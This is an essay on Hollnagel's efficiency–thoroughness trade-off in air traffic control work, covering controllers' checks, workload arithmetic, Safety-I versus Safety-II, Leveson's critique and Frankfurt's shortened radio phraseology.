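# The efficiency–thoroughness trade-off in air traffic controllers' everyday work

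## What air traffic controllers check, and when

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Controllers on the ground watch aircraft on a radar display or through a tower window, tell pilots by radio which route, height and speed to fly, and hand each flight from one controller to the next until it reaches its parking stand. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs most of this service and writes the rules for it. The FAA's *General Control* lists preventing collisions as the system's primary purpose and a "safe, orderly, and expeditious flow" of traffic as an additional one.

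A controller handles several flights at once, and errors can arise with any of them. The label on the radar display may belong to a different aircraft, or the pilot may have misheard the last instruction. A full check before acting means comparing the aircraft's actual position, level, runway and type, and the pilot's reply, with what the controller requires. This takes time. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel coined the term efficiency–thoroughness trade-off for the way people balance time spent preparing and checking an action against time spent doing it. Air traffic control is convenient for studying this balance because its rulebooks describe the checks in unusual detail. The examples here come from the American rules; the numbers vary somewhat from country to country.

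### Towers, approach rooms and en-route centres

Tower controllers manage the runways, the taxiways and the air immediately around an airport, largely by looking out of the window. Approach controllers usually work at radar displays, taking arriving flights from higher up and further out and lining them up for the runway. En-route controllers work in large centres and handle flights in the cruise and the early descent. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, with a small team responsible for each.

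The jobs within a team are called positions. The FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities* assigns the radio and the radar display to the radar controller. A second person, the radar associate, handles the flight data and the phone lines to neighbouring sectors. Busy sectors may add a coordinator. In a tower, the local controller handles the runways, the ground controller handles the taxiways, and other positions handle flight data and departure clearances. The FAA does not present these divisions as absolute. The tasks "remain the same whether one, two, or three people are working", so a controller working alone must do the associate's checks as well as the radar controller's. When one person does two control jobs, controllers call the positions combined.

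### Separation

Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. Gyles and Bearman (2025), in *Co-constructing safety*, give the usual minimum as 1,000 feet vertically or 5 nautical miles horizontally. Only one of the two is required, so aircraft may cross at the same point on the map if they are 1,000 feet apart in height, and they may fly at the same height if they stay 5 miles apart. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would close a 5-mile gap in about 19 seconds.

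The minimum sideways distance between aircraft shrinks closer to an airport. Under the FAA's *Radar Separation*, approach controllers can generally use 3 miles when the aircraft are within 40 miles of the radar antenna. They can use 2.5 miles on the last 10 miles before the runway if several conditions are met, including that landing aircraft spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average. Wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind an aircraft, increases the minimum again. The FAA sorts aircraft into nine wake categories, and an aircraft on approach behind one from category A needs between 5 and 8 miles, depending on its own category. Under pilot-applied visual separation, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes over the task of staying clear of it.

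When two aircraft come closer than the required minimum, controllers call it a loss of separation. Most such events are not near-collisions. Gyles and Bearman cite Australian figures of roughly 50 losses of separation a year attributed to controllers, about six of which could have escalated into a catastrophe.

### One arrival, from cruise to runway

When an airliner is about to cross into a new en-route sector, its current controller starts a handoff, the transfer of the aircraft to the next controller. The flight appears on the next controller's display as a radar target with a data block, a label showing its call sign and height. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* divides the checks between the two controllers. The receiving controller must make sure that the label belongs to the target before accepting the handoff, and must issue any restriction the aircraft needs to enter the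 sector safely. The transferring controller must resolve any conflict with other traffic in the old sector before telling the pilot to change to the new radio frequency. In en-route centres, a controller who accepts the handoff is also considered to have received any heading or speed shown on the label's fourth line, and must ask about that line if they do not understand it.

Then the pilot calls in, and the controller can check the height shown in the label, which comes from the aircraft's transponder. The FAA's *Beacon/ADS-B Systems* allows the controller to treat this height as valid if it differs by less than 300 feet from the one the pilot reports. Centres that share the FAA's en-route computer system do not normally repeat the check on flights from one another, so an airliner can cross much of the country after a single check. Controllers check the height again when an approach facility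 accepts the flight.

To check an aircraft's route, the team compares the radar display with the flight progress strips, the paper or electronic slips on which controllers note the instructions they have given each flight. The FAA has the radar controller scan the display and compare it with the strips, while the associate scans the strips and compares them with the display. When two people are working, either one can therefore notice an aircraft that has drifted off its cleared route.

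When the airliner needs to descend, the controller looks for traffic on the way down, picks a level and says it over the radio. The pilot then repeats it, which is called a readback. International rules, reproduced in the SKYbrary article *Read-back or Hear-back*, require readbacks of route clearances, levels, headings, speeds, altimeter settings and anything that involves entering, crossing or using a runway. They also require the controller to listen and correct any discrepancy at once. The FAA's *Radio and Interphone Communications* also requires the pilot's reply to include the call sign, which guards against the wrong pilot following the instruction. A correct readback shows only that the pilot heard the instruction, so some minutes later the controller has to remember to check whether the aircraft actually levelled off.

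A second handoff takes the flight to approach control. Aircraft type starts to matter here because the controller has to leave the right wake gap behind each aircraft. The gap must still be there when the leading aircraft crosses the start of the runway, so the controller has to judge how much the follower will catch up. For the biggest aircraft, controllers add "heavy" or "super" to the call sign in radio calls as a reminder of type.

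The tower is the last stage. Under the FAA's *Arrival Procedures and Separation*, an airliner may not cross the landing threshold until the aircraft that landed before it is clear of the runway. The rule is less strict for lighter aircraft in daylight. The local controller can give the landing clearance before the runway is empty if they can see where the aircraft are and judge that the runway will be free in time. The controller therefore predicts that the runway will be clear and later checks that it is, with other work in between.

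The FAA's *Airport Traffic Control* requires the local controller to make sure the runway is clear of all known vehicles, equipment and people before a landing aircraft crosses the threshold. The ground controller must get the local controller's approval for every crossing of an active runway and report when it is complete. Local controllers must also scan the runways by eye "to the maximum extent possible", and ground controllers must help them.

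### How long each check takes, and what comes after it

Individual checks are short. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, assigned a time to each task that three control positions perform for one departure under visual flight rules. The three positions spent a total of 242 seconds on the flight, including 21 seconds looking for conflicts on the strips and the radar and 30 seconds writing on the strips. The table below uses times from the nearest IFATCA task, but an airline arrival involves different work, so they show only roughly how long each check takes.

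| Check | Who makes it | Rough time | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity at handoff | Receiving controller | 4–5 seconds, one look at the radar | The pilot's first call; the transferring controller |
| Level | Radar controller | Part of a first call of 8–10 seconds | The associate; the next facility; conflict alert |
| Route | Radar controller and associate | 2–5 seconds for the strip, 4–5 for the radar | The next controller |
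| Readback | Whoever gave the instruction | A few seconds of listening | The associate, if listening; a later look at the radar; conflict alert |
| Traffic in the old sector, before the frequency change | Transferring controller | 4–5 seconds for the radar, more if there is a conflict | The receiving controller; conflict alert |
| Aircraft type, for wake spacing | Approach controller | 2–5 seconds to read it | "Heavy" or "super" in the call sign; the tower; the pilots |
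| Runway occupancy | Local controller | 3–5 seconds, one look outside | The ground controller; runway alarms where fitted; the pilots |

A backstop is a later person, procedure or alarm meant to catch what an earlier check missed. Several of the backstops in the table depend on circumstances. For example, the en-route associate monitors the radio only "when not performing higher priority duties", so a second person may not be listening to a readback. The FAA also requires controllers who notice danger to an aircraft that a colleague is handling to pass on the warning, and not to assume that the colleague has seen it.

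Conflict alert, called short-term conflict alert (STCA) in many countries, is the main automatic safeguard for aircraft in the air. A computer projects their paths a short way ahead and warns the controller if two of them are going to come too close. Because this kind of system detects conflicts between aircraft, it gives no warning if a pilot mishears a level and no other aircraft is near. The mistake then remains until another aircraft comes along or somebody checks. Most airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, which warns the pilots directly.

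Some large airports have a similar alarm for runways, which the FAA calls safety logic. The rules let this alarm replace part of a check. When it is fully working and the weather is good enough, a controller may clear one aircraft to land while another is waiting in position on the same runway. Without it, the controller must withhold the clearance until the waiting aircraft has begun its take-off roll or left the runway.

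### One person's eyes, ears and radio time

Even if a look at the radar takes only five seconds, a controller can't make every check every time, because the time available for each flight is limited. Training slides from ICAO (2014), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, use 36 seconds as the average time a controller interacts with a flight in a sector. If flights take six minutes (360 seconds) to cross the sector, its capacity is ten aircraft, and at that point the controller has no spare time. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* replaced the American flight-time table with a workload-based method in 2019, so the 36-second rule no longer applies in the United States, but it gives a rough idea of how much time a controller has for each flight.

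Controllers spend most of that time doing things for the flight. The Transportation Research Board's *Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010) reviewed a computer model that the FAA used to estimate workload. According to the review, the model allowed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds of radar monitoring for each minute a flight spent in the sector. A ten-minute crossing would therefore get two to eight seconds of monitoring, and eight seconds is enough for one or two good looks. These figures are modelling assumptions, not measured times.

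Adding up the seconds also gives only a rough picture, because the checks use the same few mental faculties. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's review of human factors in air traffic control, describes the mechanisms. People search a crowded display largely one item at a time, so each extra aircraft makes them likelier to miss the important one. Speaking disrupts the short-term memory for words and digits, which a controller needs to compare a readback with the instruction. Visual scanning disrupts the spatial memory that holds the picture of the traffic. So a controller who talks to one pilot while trying to remember another's level is likely to forget something, however diligent.

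Only one person can usefully speak on a radio frequency at a time, so every confirmation a controller asks for delays an instruction to somebody else. The FAA requires controllers to monitor their radio frequencies and phone lines continuously, and a controller working alone must monitor both. In a tower, a controller who looks down at a strip or a display is also not watching the runway.

Expectation makes this worse, because controllers tend to hear the readback they expect. The National Research Council attributes the classic "hear back" error to this tendency, in which the pilot repeats the wrong level and the controller hears the right one. A wrong readback is easy to correct once somebody notices it, but noticing it takes steady attention to hundreds of correct ones. Controllers also forget to go back and look, and a note on a strip helps by serving as a standing reminder. The Council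 found that controllers are less likely to forget a change they wrote down themselves than one the computer entered for them, which is a reason to spend those 30 seconds writing.

The FAA's order acknowledges that controllers may be unable to provide "additional services", meaning those beyond separation and safety alerts. The reasons it lists include workload, congested frequencies and "the physical inability to scan and detect". It lists no such reasons for separation, which has first priority.

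### Efficiency as the goal, safety as the condition

Gyles and Bearman describe efficiency as usually the primary goal of air traffic control, with safety as a constraint controllers must satisfy. This seems to reverse the FAA's wording, which puts preventing collisions first. I think the two are compatible if we ask what a controller is trying to achieve at a given moment.

 

A controller's job is to get flights to their destinations with little delay, close to their plans and with pilots' requests granted where possible, while keeping aircraft at least the required distance apart. Separation can't be the only goal, because grounding every flight would achieve it. An engineer would describe the job as minimising delay subject to a minimum separation.

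In a problem of that form, a gap larger than the minimum has no benefit in itself, and it reduces the landing rate. An aircraft on final approach at 150 knots covers 2.5 miles in a minute, so arrivals spaced 2.5 miles apart land at a rate of sixty an hour, and those spaced 5 miles apart at thirty. Controllers do add room when they are unsure of something, but at a busy airport this delays the aircraft queuing behind.

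Controllers' ranking of goals changes when separation is under threat. Safety then becomes the primary goal, Gyles and Bearman write, and controllers sacrifice the others to it. A controller who sees the gap between two aircraft on final approach closing too fast will send the second one around for another attempt and accept the delay.

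## The efficiency–thoroughness trade-off and its critics

Hollnagel's efficiency–thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) is about small choices between care and speed, such as whether a controller looks at a label a second time or goes back to see if an aircraft levelled off. Most choices between care and speed are too small for anyone to notice, although everyone on the frequency can hear a controller put safety before flow by sending an aircraft around. Hollnagel means ETTO to apply to all kinds of work, and much of the argument about it comes from hospitals.

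### What Hollnagel claims

In *The ETTO Principle*, a slide presentation on air traffic management, Hollnagel (2013) states that people and organisations "practically always make a trade-off" between the resources they use to prepare an activity and those they use to do it. Preparing includes recognising the situation, choosing what to do and planning it, so a full check counts as preparation.

Hounsgaard, a quality specialist who has worked with Hollnagel since 2011, defines thoroughness and efficiency in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (2018). People are thorough if they act only once they are confident that the conditions for success exist and that the action will have no unwanted result. They are efficient if they use just enough resources to get an acceptable result.

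Hollnagel concludes that nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at the same time, and that no activity is likely to succeed without some minimum of each. A controller who prepares for too long will neglect pending actions and miss new events, while one who prepares too little will overlook preconditions and see the results they expect.

Hollnagel's claim covers more than busy people cutting corners. On his account, a controller with three aircraft in the sector also trades off efficiency and thoroughness, and extra traffic only shifts the balance towards efficiency. *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, a guidance page from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists demand, pressure, resources and constraints among the conditions that shift the balance. One of its examples is an airport that schedules flights close to its capacity and so needs consistently efficient work from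 everyone. Managers can also shift the balance towards thoroughness by giving priority to safety and quality.

The principle is older than Hollnagel's 2009 book, *The ETTO Principle*. Vinson's blog post *Failures and ETTO* (2006) quotes a page about it that Hollnagel had written at Linköping University. In that page, Hollnagel already complained that people demand thoroughness only after favouring efficiency has turned out badly.

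### The rules of thumb

People seldom calculate how much checking is worthwhile. Instead, they use rules of thumb, which are quick judgements that replace a full check. Hollnagel groups these rules as work-related, cognitive and collective. Hounsgaard gives the 17 work-related rules in one numbered list, and the table sorts them by why a person might use them.

| Group | Hollnagel's rules |
|---|---|
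| Work-related: it seems right | "It looks fine"; "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" |
| Work-related: it was right before | "It normally works"; "It is normally OK, there is no need to check"; "We always do it in this way here" |
| Work-related: other people | "It has been checked earlier by someone else"; "It will be checked later by someone else"; "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide"; "If you don't say anything, I won't either" |
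| Work-related: time or resources are short | "We must not use too much of X"; "There is no time (or resources) to do it now"; "It must be ready in time"; "We must get this done"; "Doing it this way is much quicker" |
| Work-related: little depends on it | "It is good enough for now"; "It is not really important" |
| Work-related: memory | "I cannot remember how to do it" |
| Cognitive (individual) | Confirmation bias; judgement under uncertainty; cognitive primitives; cognitive style; reactions to information input overload and underload |
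| Collective (organisation) | Double-bind; negative reporting; reduce redundancy; reduce unnecessary cost; meet "production" targets |

The cognitive entries are names for mental habits. "Cognitive primitives", for example, are the habits of matching a situation to a familiar one and assuming that what usually happens will happen again. A controller shows confirmation bias when a pilot reads back the wrong level and the controller hears the one they expected.

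The Human Diver's *Being Efficient?* (2022), an essay for diving instructors, explains two of the collective entries, which describe organisations. Under negative reporting, staff report only what goes wrong, and everyone takes silence to mean there is no problem. In a double bind, the official policy is that safety comes first, but staff understand that production takes priority when the two conflict.

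The rules about other people are especially relevant to air traffic control because it has many backstops. Each backstop gives a controller a reason to check less, and the reason is true, since somebody else will look at the flight later.

### Why a shortcut is reasonable and why people repeat it

In a hypothetical case, a full check of a radar label takes five seconds, one label in 1,000 is wrong, and the check catches 95% of wrong labels. A controller would spend nearly an hour and a half on checks for each wrong label found. Every check takes time while another pilot is waiting to speak, but few checks find an error, and finding one may bring no benefit if the next controller would have caught it anyway. A sensible controller facing those odds will sometimes skip the check.

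When controllers skip a five-second check, nearly always nothing happens. They save the time and gain one more reason to think the check was unnecessary. Hollnagel illustrates this with a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick his employer provided. He had done this about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, without injury. Using the stick would have meant picking it up, placing it on the board and removing it each time.

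Shortcuts become harder to see when several people rely on one another. Hounsgaard describes a Danish case involving a general practitioner, a hospital and a spine centre, in which patients had CT scans for suspected cancer. The general practitioner was supposed to read the full text of the scan result but read only the headings. This normally worked and left more time for other patients. The practitioner assumed that the headings included any incidental finding that needed action, but the hospital followed its procedure and put only the main finding there. Physicians at the spine centre were supposed to assess the scan before admission. They normally looked only at the referral and the patient's age, because they had to assess every referral the same day and the other two had already checked. As a result, an incidental finding in the body of the text could be reported without anyone acting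 on it.

Hollnagel calls the job as procedures describe it work-as-imagined, and the job as people do it work-as-done. The people doing the work can also confuse the two, as managers do. At the spine centre, six physicians sorted referrals under a procedure with two categories of patient, "urgent" and "normal". They had begun to add grades such as "urgent +" and "urgent ++", but each was convinced that the other five followed the procedure and needed no extra categories.

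### Safety-I, Safety-II and the claim of a common process

Hollnagel builds an argument about safety management on this account of shortcuts. He co-wrote EUROCONTROL's white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, which contrasts two definitions of safety. Under Safety-I, a workplace is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, so managers look for the causes of accidents and remove them or add barriers against them. Under Safety-II, it is safe when as many things as possible go right. If one event in 10,000 fails, managers study the other 9,999 as well as the failure, to learn how people make ordinary work succeed.

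According to Hollnagel, Safety-I assumes that success and failure come about in different ways. People succeed when they work as imagined, and they fail when something breaks or somebody errs. He thinks both come from the same process. Procedures can't cover every condition, so people adjust, and because time and information are limited, their adjustments are approximate. These adjustments are usually good enough, but sometimes several combine badly and cause an incident in which nobody did anything unusual.

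One of his aviation examples is a pushback, in which a tractor pushes an airliner away from its gate. Ground crews work for many airlines with different procedures, so they often use a general procedure of their own. The driver got a thumbs-up and began to push. The pilots didn't realise he was about to start and were still waiting to be asked to release the parking brake. The driver felt resistance and applied more power, and the nose landing gear collapsed. The same general procedure had presumably worked on many other pushbacks.

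Hollnagel concludes that managers who suppress adjustments to prevent failures will also lose the successes that depend on those adjustments. This is the most disputed part of his argument.

### Two checkers who trust each other

The following example is invented, but it shows how large the effect of combined shortcuts can be. Two people handle the same items one after the other. One item in 1,000 is wrong. A full check catches 95% of wrong items and so misses 5%. If both people always check, the errors that get through are

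0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0000025, or 2.5 per million items.

Now suppose that each trusts the other and makes a full check only 20% of the time. Each catches 20% × 95% = 19% of wrong items and lets 81% through, which gives

0.001 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.000656, or about 656 per million items.

Roughly 260 times as many errors get through. One person working alone who always checked would let through only 50 errors per million.

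Yet 99.93% of the items still turn out fine, and somebody who handles 1,000 of them has about a 52% chance of seeing no bad outcome. If both people always checked, that chance would be 99.8%. A clean run of 1,000 items is therefore less than twice as likely with careful checking as with careless checking, so the two people can learn very little from it about how carefully they are checking.

Each person's shortcut is also reasonable, given what they believe about the other. If a colleague always checks, a second check can stop only the errors the colleague misses, which is about one error per 21,000 items. At five seconds a check, that is 29 hours of work for each error stopped. If the colleague really checks only a fifth of the items, a second check stops about one error per 1,300 items, which takes less than two hours. Both people think that stopping one error would take them 29 hours of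 checking, when it would take less than two. The spine centre's physicians were similarly mistaken about their colleagues.

The calculation assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If the same misleading label would fool both of them, the second person catches fewer errors than calculated, and more than 2.5 errors per million get through even when both always check.

### Drift and the normalization of deviance

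People come to check only 20% of the items over time, not through a single decision. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed in 1997 that people looking for efficiency move gradually towards the boundary of safe behaviour. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, draws on his idea and stresses that people usually can't tell where the boundary is until they cross it and have an incident. They may also cross it without learning where it is, because most crossings do no harm.

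The same invented numbers show why people may not notice the drift:

| Share of items each person fully checks | Errors that get through, per million | Chance of no bad outcome in 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 99.8% |
| 80% | 58 | 94% |
| 50% | 276 | 76% |
| 20% | 656 | 52% |

At every stage, the most likely outcome over 1,000 items is that nothing goes wrong, even though the error rate has risen more than twentyfold by the time each person checks 80%.

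The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, which she called the normalization of deviance, in her study of NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made the damage look more normal. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) discusses Vaughan's research alongside Hollnagel's school of resilience engineering.

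These ideas overlap with Hollnagel's, but the trade-off he describes could stay at the same level for decades, whereas Rasmussen expects the amount of checking to fall over time and Vaughan expects the group to stop seeing the practice as a deviation. An organisation can therefore have plenty of trade-offs and little drift, for example if supervisors regularly compare current practice with practice a year earlier.

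Recent studies of hospitals describe the same danger. According to *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (2026), clinicians who work around bad software make it appear adequate, and their colleagues take the absence of incidents to mean that there is no problem. *Why digital health fails silently* (2026) adds that informal practices can gradually replace formal safeguards without the organisation noticing. Managers can also start the process. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), a study of nurses, traces workarounds to rules written without consulting the people who deliver the care.

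### Can any observation refute the principle?

It's hard to see what behaviour could count against the claim that people practically always trade efficiency against thoroughness. The claim fits a controller who checks a label (thoroughness) as well as one who doesn't (efficiency). After an accident, an analyst can always find a shortcut, because somebody could always have checked something more. Hollnagel made this problem worse in 2006 by calling human adaptability the reason for failures but "never the cause", since it's unclear what evidence could distinguish a reason from a cause.

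The principle's general form, that time spent on one thing is not available for another, is close to a truism. It can still be useful, since many accident investigators write as if time were unlimited, but researchers can't test it by observation.

Some of Hollnagel's claims about the trade-off are testable. If demand shifts the balance between efficiency and thoroughness, controllers should check less as traffic rises. If success and failure come from the same process, surveys of normal shifts should find that the shortcuts investigators identify before incidents are also common when no incident follows. And if suppressing shortcuts also suppresses success, enforcing a check should cause delays or reduce flexibility.

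In the invented example, neither person made a full check on 64% of the items that turned out fine, so Hollnagel is right that the omission is normal. Among the items that went wrong, the figure is about 97.5%, and an investigator who saw only those items would call the missing checks the cause. The omission does raise the chance of a bad outcome, from 2.5 per million when both people check an item to 1,000 per million when neither does. The claim of a common process therefore fairly describes what the two people do, but it is a poor guide to how much their checking matters.

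Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, found no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II and related approaches had any effect on occupational safety and health. This doesn't refute Hollnagel's description of how people work, but it's a serious problem for anyone selling a safety programme based on it. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* criticises the field more broadly, saying that researchers have "stopped competing empirically" and that theorists fight "with keynotes and editorials".

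### Does hindsight decide what counts as too little checking?

Hollnagel says that making a trade-off is "never wrong in itself", and that people are expected to be thorough "when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient". This is fair as a criticism of investigators. If two controllers skip the same check under the same conditions and only one has an incident, their decisions were equally good or bad.

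Taken literally, though, it leaves no way to say before an accident that somebody is checking too little. Hollnagel does say that every activity needs a minimum of thoroughness, but he gives no method for finding it.

We can judge a shortcut without knowing how it turned out by asking what would happen if people took it thousands of times. In the invented example, anyone who knows how often the two people check can calculate the 656 errors per million in advance. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm an error does. That rate might be tolerable for misspelt names on a passenger list, but it would be intolerable for landing clearances onto an occupied runway. Organisations rarely record the checks people skip, so they usually don't know how often people check and can't calculate the error rate.

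Written rules can also set the minimum standard in advance. International rules require controllers to correct a wrong readback whether or not another aircraft is nearby. A controller who knowingly lets one pass has fallen short of the standard even if no harm follows, and that judgement does not depend on hindsight.

### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, published the first version of her critique in 2020. Her main target is Safety-II, but she starts with Hollnagel's claim that its rival, Safety-I, mostly reacts to accidents. She replies that this has never been the main approach in any industry. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone gets an infection, and aircraft designers analyse hazards before the first flight.

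Leveson also finds "things that go right" too vague to define safety. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more toxic waste, so the number of successes rises while safety falls. Similarly, a control tower could land every flight on time while leaving slightly too little space between aircraft. She would have engineers name the losses they want to prevent, identify the hazards that could lead to them, and design those hazards out or control them.

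She disagrees most strongly with the claim that success and failure happen in the same way. Drivers avoid collisions by braking in time. When a driver fails to brake in time and hits something, she argues, investigators already know why drivers usually brake and need to find out why this one didn't.

This works well when the accident contains something that normal work lacks. It works less well for the saw operator, who did the same thing on the day he lost his thumb as on the 1,500 occasions before. One of Leveson's own cases is similar. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, with no ill effects, but nobody had told the nurse that this operation, which was new to the hospital, required it. The electronic record did not specify who was responsible for giving the drug, and everyone involved thought someone else was doing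 it. Hollnagel could have used this as an example of "It will be checked later by someone else".

They differ on what to do next. Leveson would change the handoff between doctor and nurse, the assignment of responsibility and the record system. She would put little trust in a study of earlier operations that went well, because the staff had learned from those operations that nobody needed to ask about the drug. Her other example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that operators used hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose. She writes that people who skip steps and see no harm learn to do unsafe things.

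This is a good argument against trying to learn from success by counting successes, but a weaker one against watching how people work when nothing goes wrong. An observer who had asked the hospital's staff who was responsible for the drug could have found the gap before any patient was harmed.

Leveson also rejects the claim that managers can't achieve safety by constraining how people work. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In the Germanwings crash, a co-pilot used the locked door to shut the captain out and flew into a mountain, but Leveson judges that the door prevents more harm than it causes. In air traffic control, the separation minimum is a constraint. Controllers have great freedom in how they keep aircraft 5 miles apart, but they can't reduce the distance to 3 miles just because traffic is light. Hollnagel's warning is more plausible for procedures that dictate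 every step than for limits like this.

### The replies to Leveson

Part of the dispute is about labels. EUROCONTROL calls Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and expects most existing methods to remain in use, because most adverse events are fairly simple. A Danish response to Leveson's 2020 version, patientsikkerhed.dk's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, points out that she draws on methods from the Second World War. That is a fair objection to the "III" in her title, but the methods' age is not evidence that they fail.

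A more substantial reply concerns how far designers can eliminate hazards. *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post comparing the two camps, reports that Leveson sees reliance on human adaptation as dangerous and a sign that the designers have not done their job. Resilience engineers see it as unavoidable because complex systems are too messy for designers to foresee everything.

In Leveson's 2026 paper, the two positions are closer than this suggests. She accepts that people usually vary their work for good reasons and that they must be able to handle surprises. She adds that they can do so only if the design gives them accurate information in time and some means of acting on it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, trained operators tried to respond, but the loss of electricity had disabled their instruments and controls. She also concedes that designers can't provide for every unforeseen event.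 The two sides still disagree about how often people will have to improvise, which probably differs between dealing with a radar label and dealing with a thunderstorm over the arrival route.

Hollnagel's ideas have become influential in medicine. Sujan (2026), in *Resilience engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, credits him with giving patient safety an alternative to models based on error and compliance. The FRAM in the title is Hollnagel's method for mapping how the parts of a job depend on one another.

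*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* (2026) applied that method to drug infusions in a veterinary hospital. The written procedures did not fit conditions in anaesthesia and emergencies, where staff had to work fast. The study recommended rewriting the procedures to fit those conditions and putting critical information in tools staff could consult quickly, so that they did not have to rely on memory. Leveson could endorse that remedy as a design change, though the researchers found the need for it by studying work-as-done.

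## Two shortcuts at Frankfurt: shorter radio calls and one controller for two runways

Hollnagel takes one of his examples of work-as-done from the controllers who guide arriving flights towards Frankfurt. They leave several words out of the standard reply to a pilot's first call, which saves about 1.7 seconds. In Frankfurt's control tower, some controllers ran two runways from one position, although the rules forbade it. Sebastian Daeunert, the tower's safety manager and a former controller, responded with a trial that made the practice legal.

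### Five missing words

Hollnagel gives the standard reply as "DLH123, Langen Radar identified, cleared OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed approved", which takes about 4.7 seconds to say. The controllers actually say "Gude, DLH123, OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed", which takes about 3.0 seconds. DLH123 is a Lufthansa flight, and Langen is the town where the controllers work. The OSMAX 25 transition is a published path towards the runways numbered 25, and "high speed" lets the pilot fly faster than the usual limit. "Gude", which the controllers add, is a greeting in the local dialect.

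| Dropped words | What they tell the pilot | What the pilot must assume without them |
|---|---|---|
| "Langen Radar" | Which unit is answering | That this is the right frequency |
| "identified" | The controller has matched the flight to a symbol on the radar display | That the controller has done so |
| "cleared" | The pilot may now fly the route | That the route is a clearance, not advance notice of one |
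| "approved" | The pilot may fly fast | That "high speed" is permission, not an order to hurry |

The call sign, route and speed remain in the shorter call. The pilot has to read back the route and speed, so the readback will still reveal a misheard transition. Readbacks are less useful for catching missing words. All Clear's *ICAO Standard Phraseology*, a guide for airline pilots, warns that omissions are harder to notice than wrong data.

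"Identified" is probably the safest word to drop. Controllers have to check the match at handoff anyway, and saying the word only fulfils a further duty listed in SKYbrary's *Identification*, to tell the pilot. A controller who leaves it out may still have made the full check, but the pilot no longer knows whether they did.

Controllers disagree about whether pilots need to be told every time that they have been identified on radar. In the pilots' web forum thread *Radar contact / Identified*, a Swedish controller, theATCO, asked why controllers repeat "identified" at each change of frequency when it takes up radio time. One reply quotes the British manual, under which a pilot inside controlled airspace needs to hear it only if the controller identified the aircraft by asking the pilot to turn. Another contributor reports that Finnish controllers say it in nearly every reply to a first call.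 Leaving it out can therefore be a shortcut in one country and correct procedure in another.

"Cleared" is harder to omit because it turns the name of a route into a clearance, which SKYbrary's ICAO-based *ATC Clearance* defines as an authorisation to proceed. When ICAO introduced longer phrases for published arrival and departure routes in 2016, it explained that they should convey the controller's intent "with no implied meaning or expectations". ICAO warns in *The Provisions* that abbreviating these phrases can lead to extra calls, readback errors and unsafe deviations.

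The Frankfurt call depends on implied meaning, which works for pilots who know the airport. *The Limits of Safety*, Daeunert's presentation on Frankfurt's busier years, lists what pilots there had learned, including "Listen because you only get information once". A Lufthansa crew that lands at Frankfurt every week knows what "OSMAX 25 Transition" means without "cleared" in front of it, but a crew on its first visit may not.

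If an unsure pilot asks a question and the exchange takes six seconds, it uses up the time saved on three or four short calls. Short calls still save time overall unless more than about 28% of pilots ask. The greater danger is a pilot who guesses wrong and doesn't ask. SKYbrary's *Standard Phraseology* calls ambiguous or non-standard wording a frequent factor in accidents and incidents. That doesn't show how much risk the wording adds, since controllers may use it just as often on days when nothing goes wrong.

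### What one second is worth

Frankfurt handles more than 50 arrivals in a peak hour, and Hollnagel counts about 14 transmissions for each one, not including readbacks. His sum assumes a saving of one second per transmission, which is more cautious than the 1.7 seconds in his example:

14 × 50 = 700 transmissions an hour

700 × 1 second = 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes

At 4.7 seconds each, the 700 transmissions would last about 55 minutes, leaving five minutes of the hour for all the readbacks. If readbacks took as long as the calls, the total would be about 110 minutes. Even at 3.0 seconds each, calls and readbacks would take 70 minutes, so the short form still wouldn't let one frequency handle all these flights.

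The controllers must therefore share the calls among several frequencies. VATSIM Germany, a hobbyist network that simulates air traffic control, divides Frankfurt's approach work among northern and southern arrival controllers and the directors who assist them. At Munich Airport, a departing pilot hears at least four voices before leaving the ground, according to the airport's *Working in the tower*. The table shows how the result changes if the frequencies share Hollnagel's 700 calls equally.

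| Number of frequencies | Calls an hour on each | Time taken at 4.7 seconds | With readbacks of equal length | Time freed by saving one second per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 55 minutes | 110 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| 2 | 350 | 27 minutes | 55 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 4 | 175 | 14 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The calculation also assumes that all 14 calls are equally long and equally easy to shorten. "Langen Radar" and "identified" belong in the first reply on a frequency, so leaving them out doesn't shorten later calls. If controllers shorten only the first reply, they save 50 × 1.7 = 85 seconds an hour on a frequency that handles all 50 arrivals.

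To save a second on each of the other calls, controllers would have to cut words that matter more. Pilots can mistake "to" for "two", so All Clear requires "flight level" or "heading" immediately before the number. On a single frequency, the time saved is probably closer to one and a half or three minutes an hour than to twelve.

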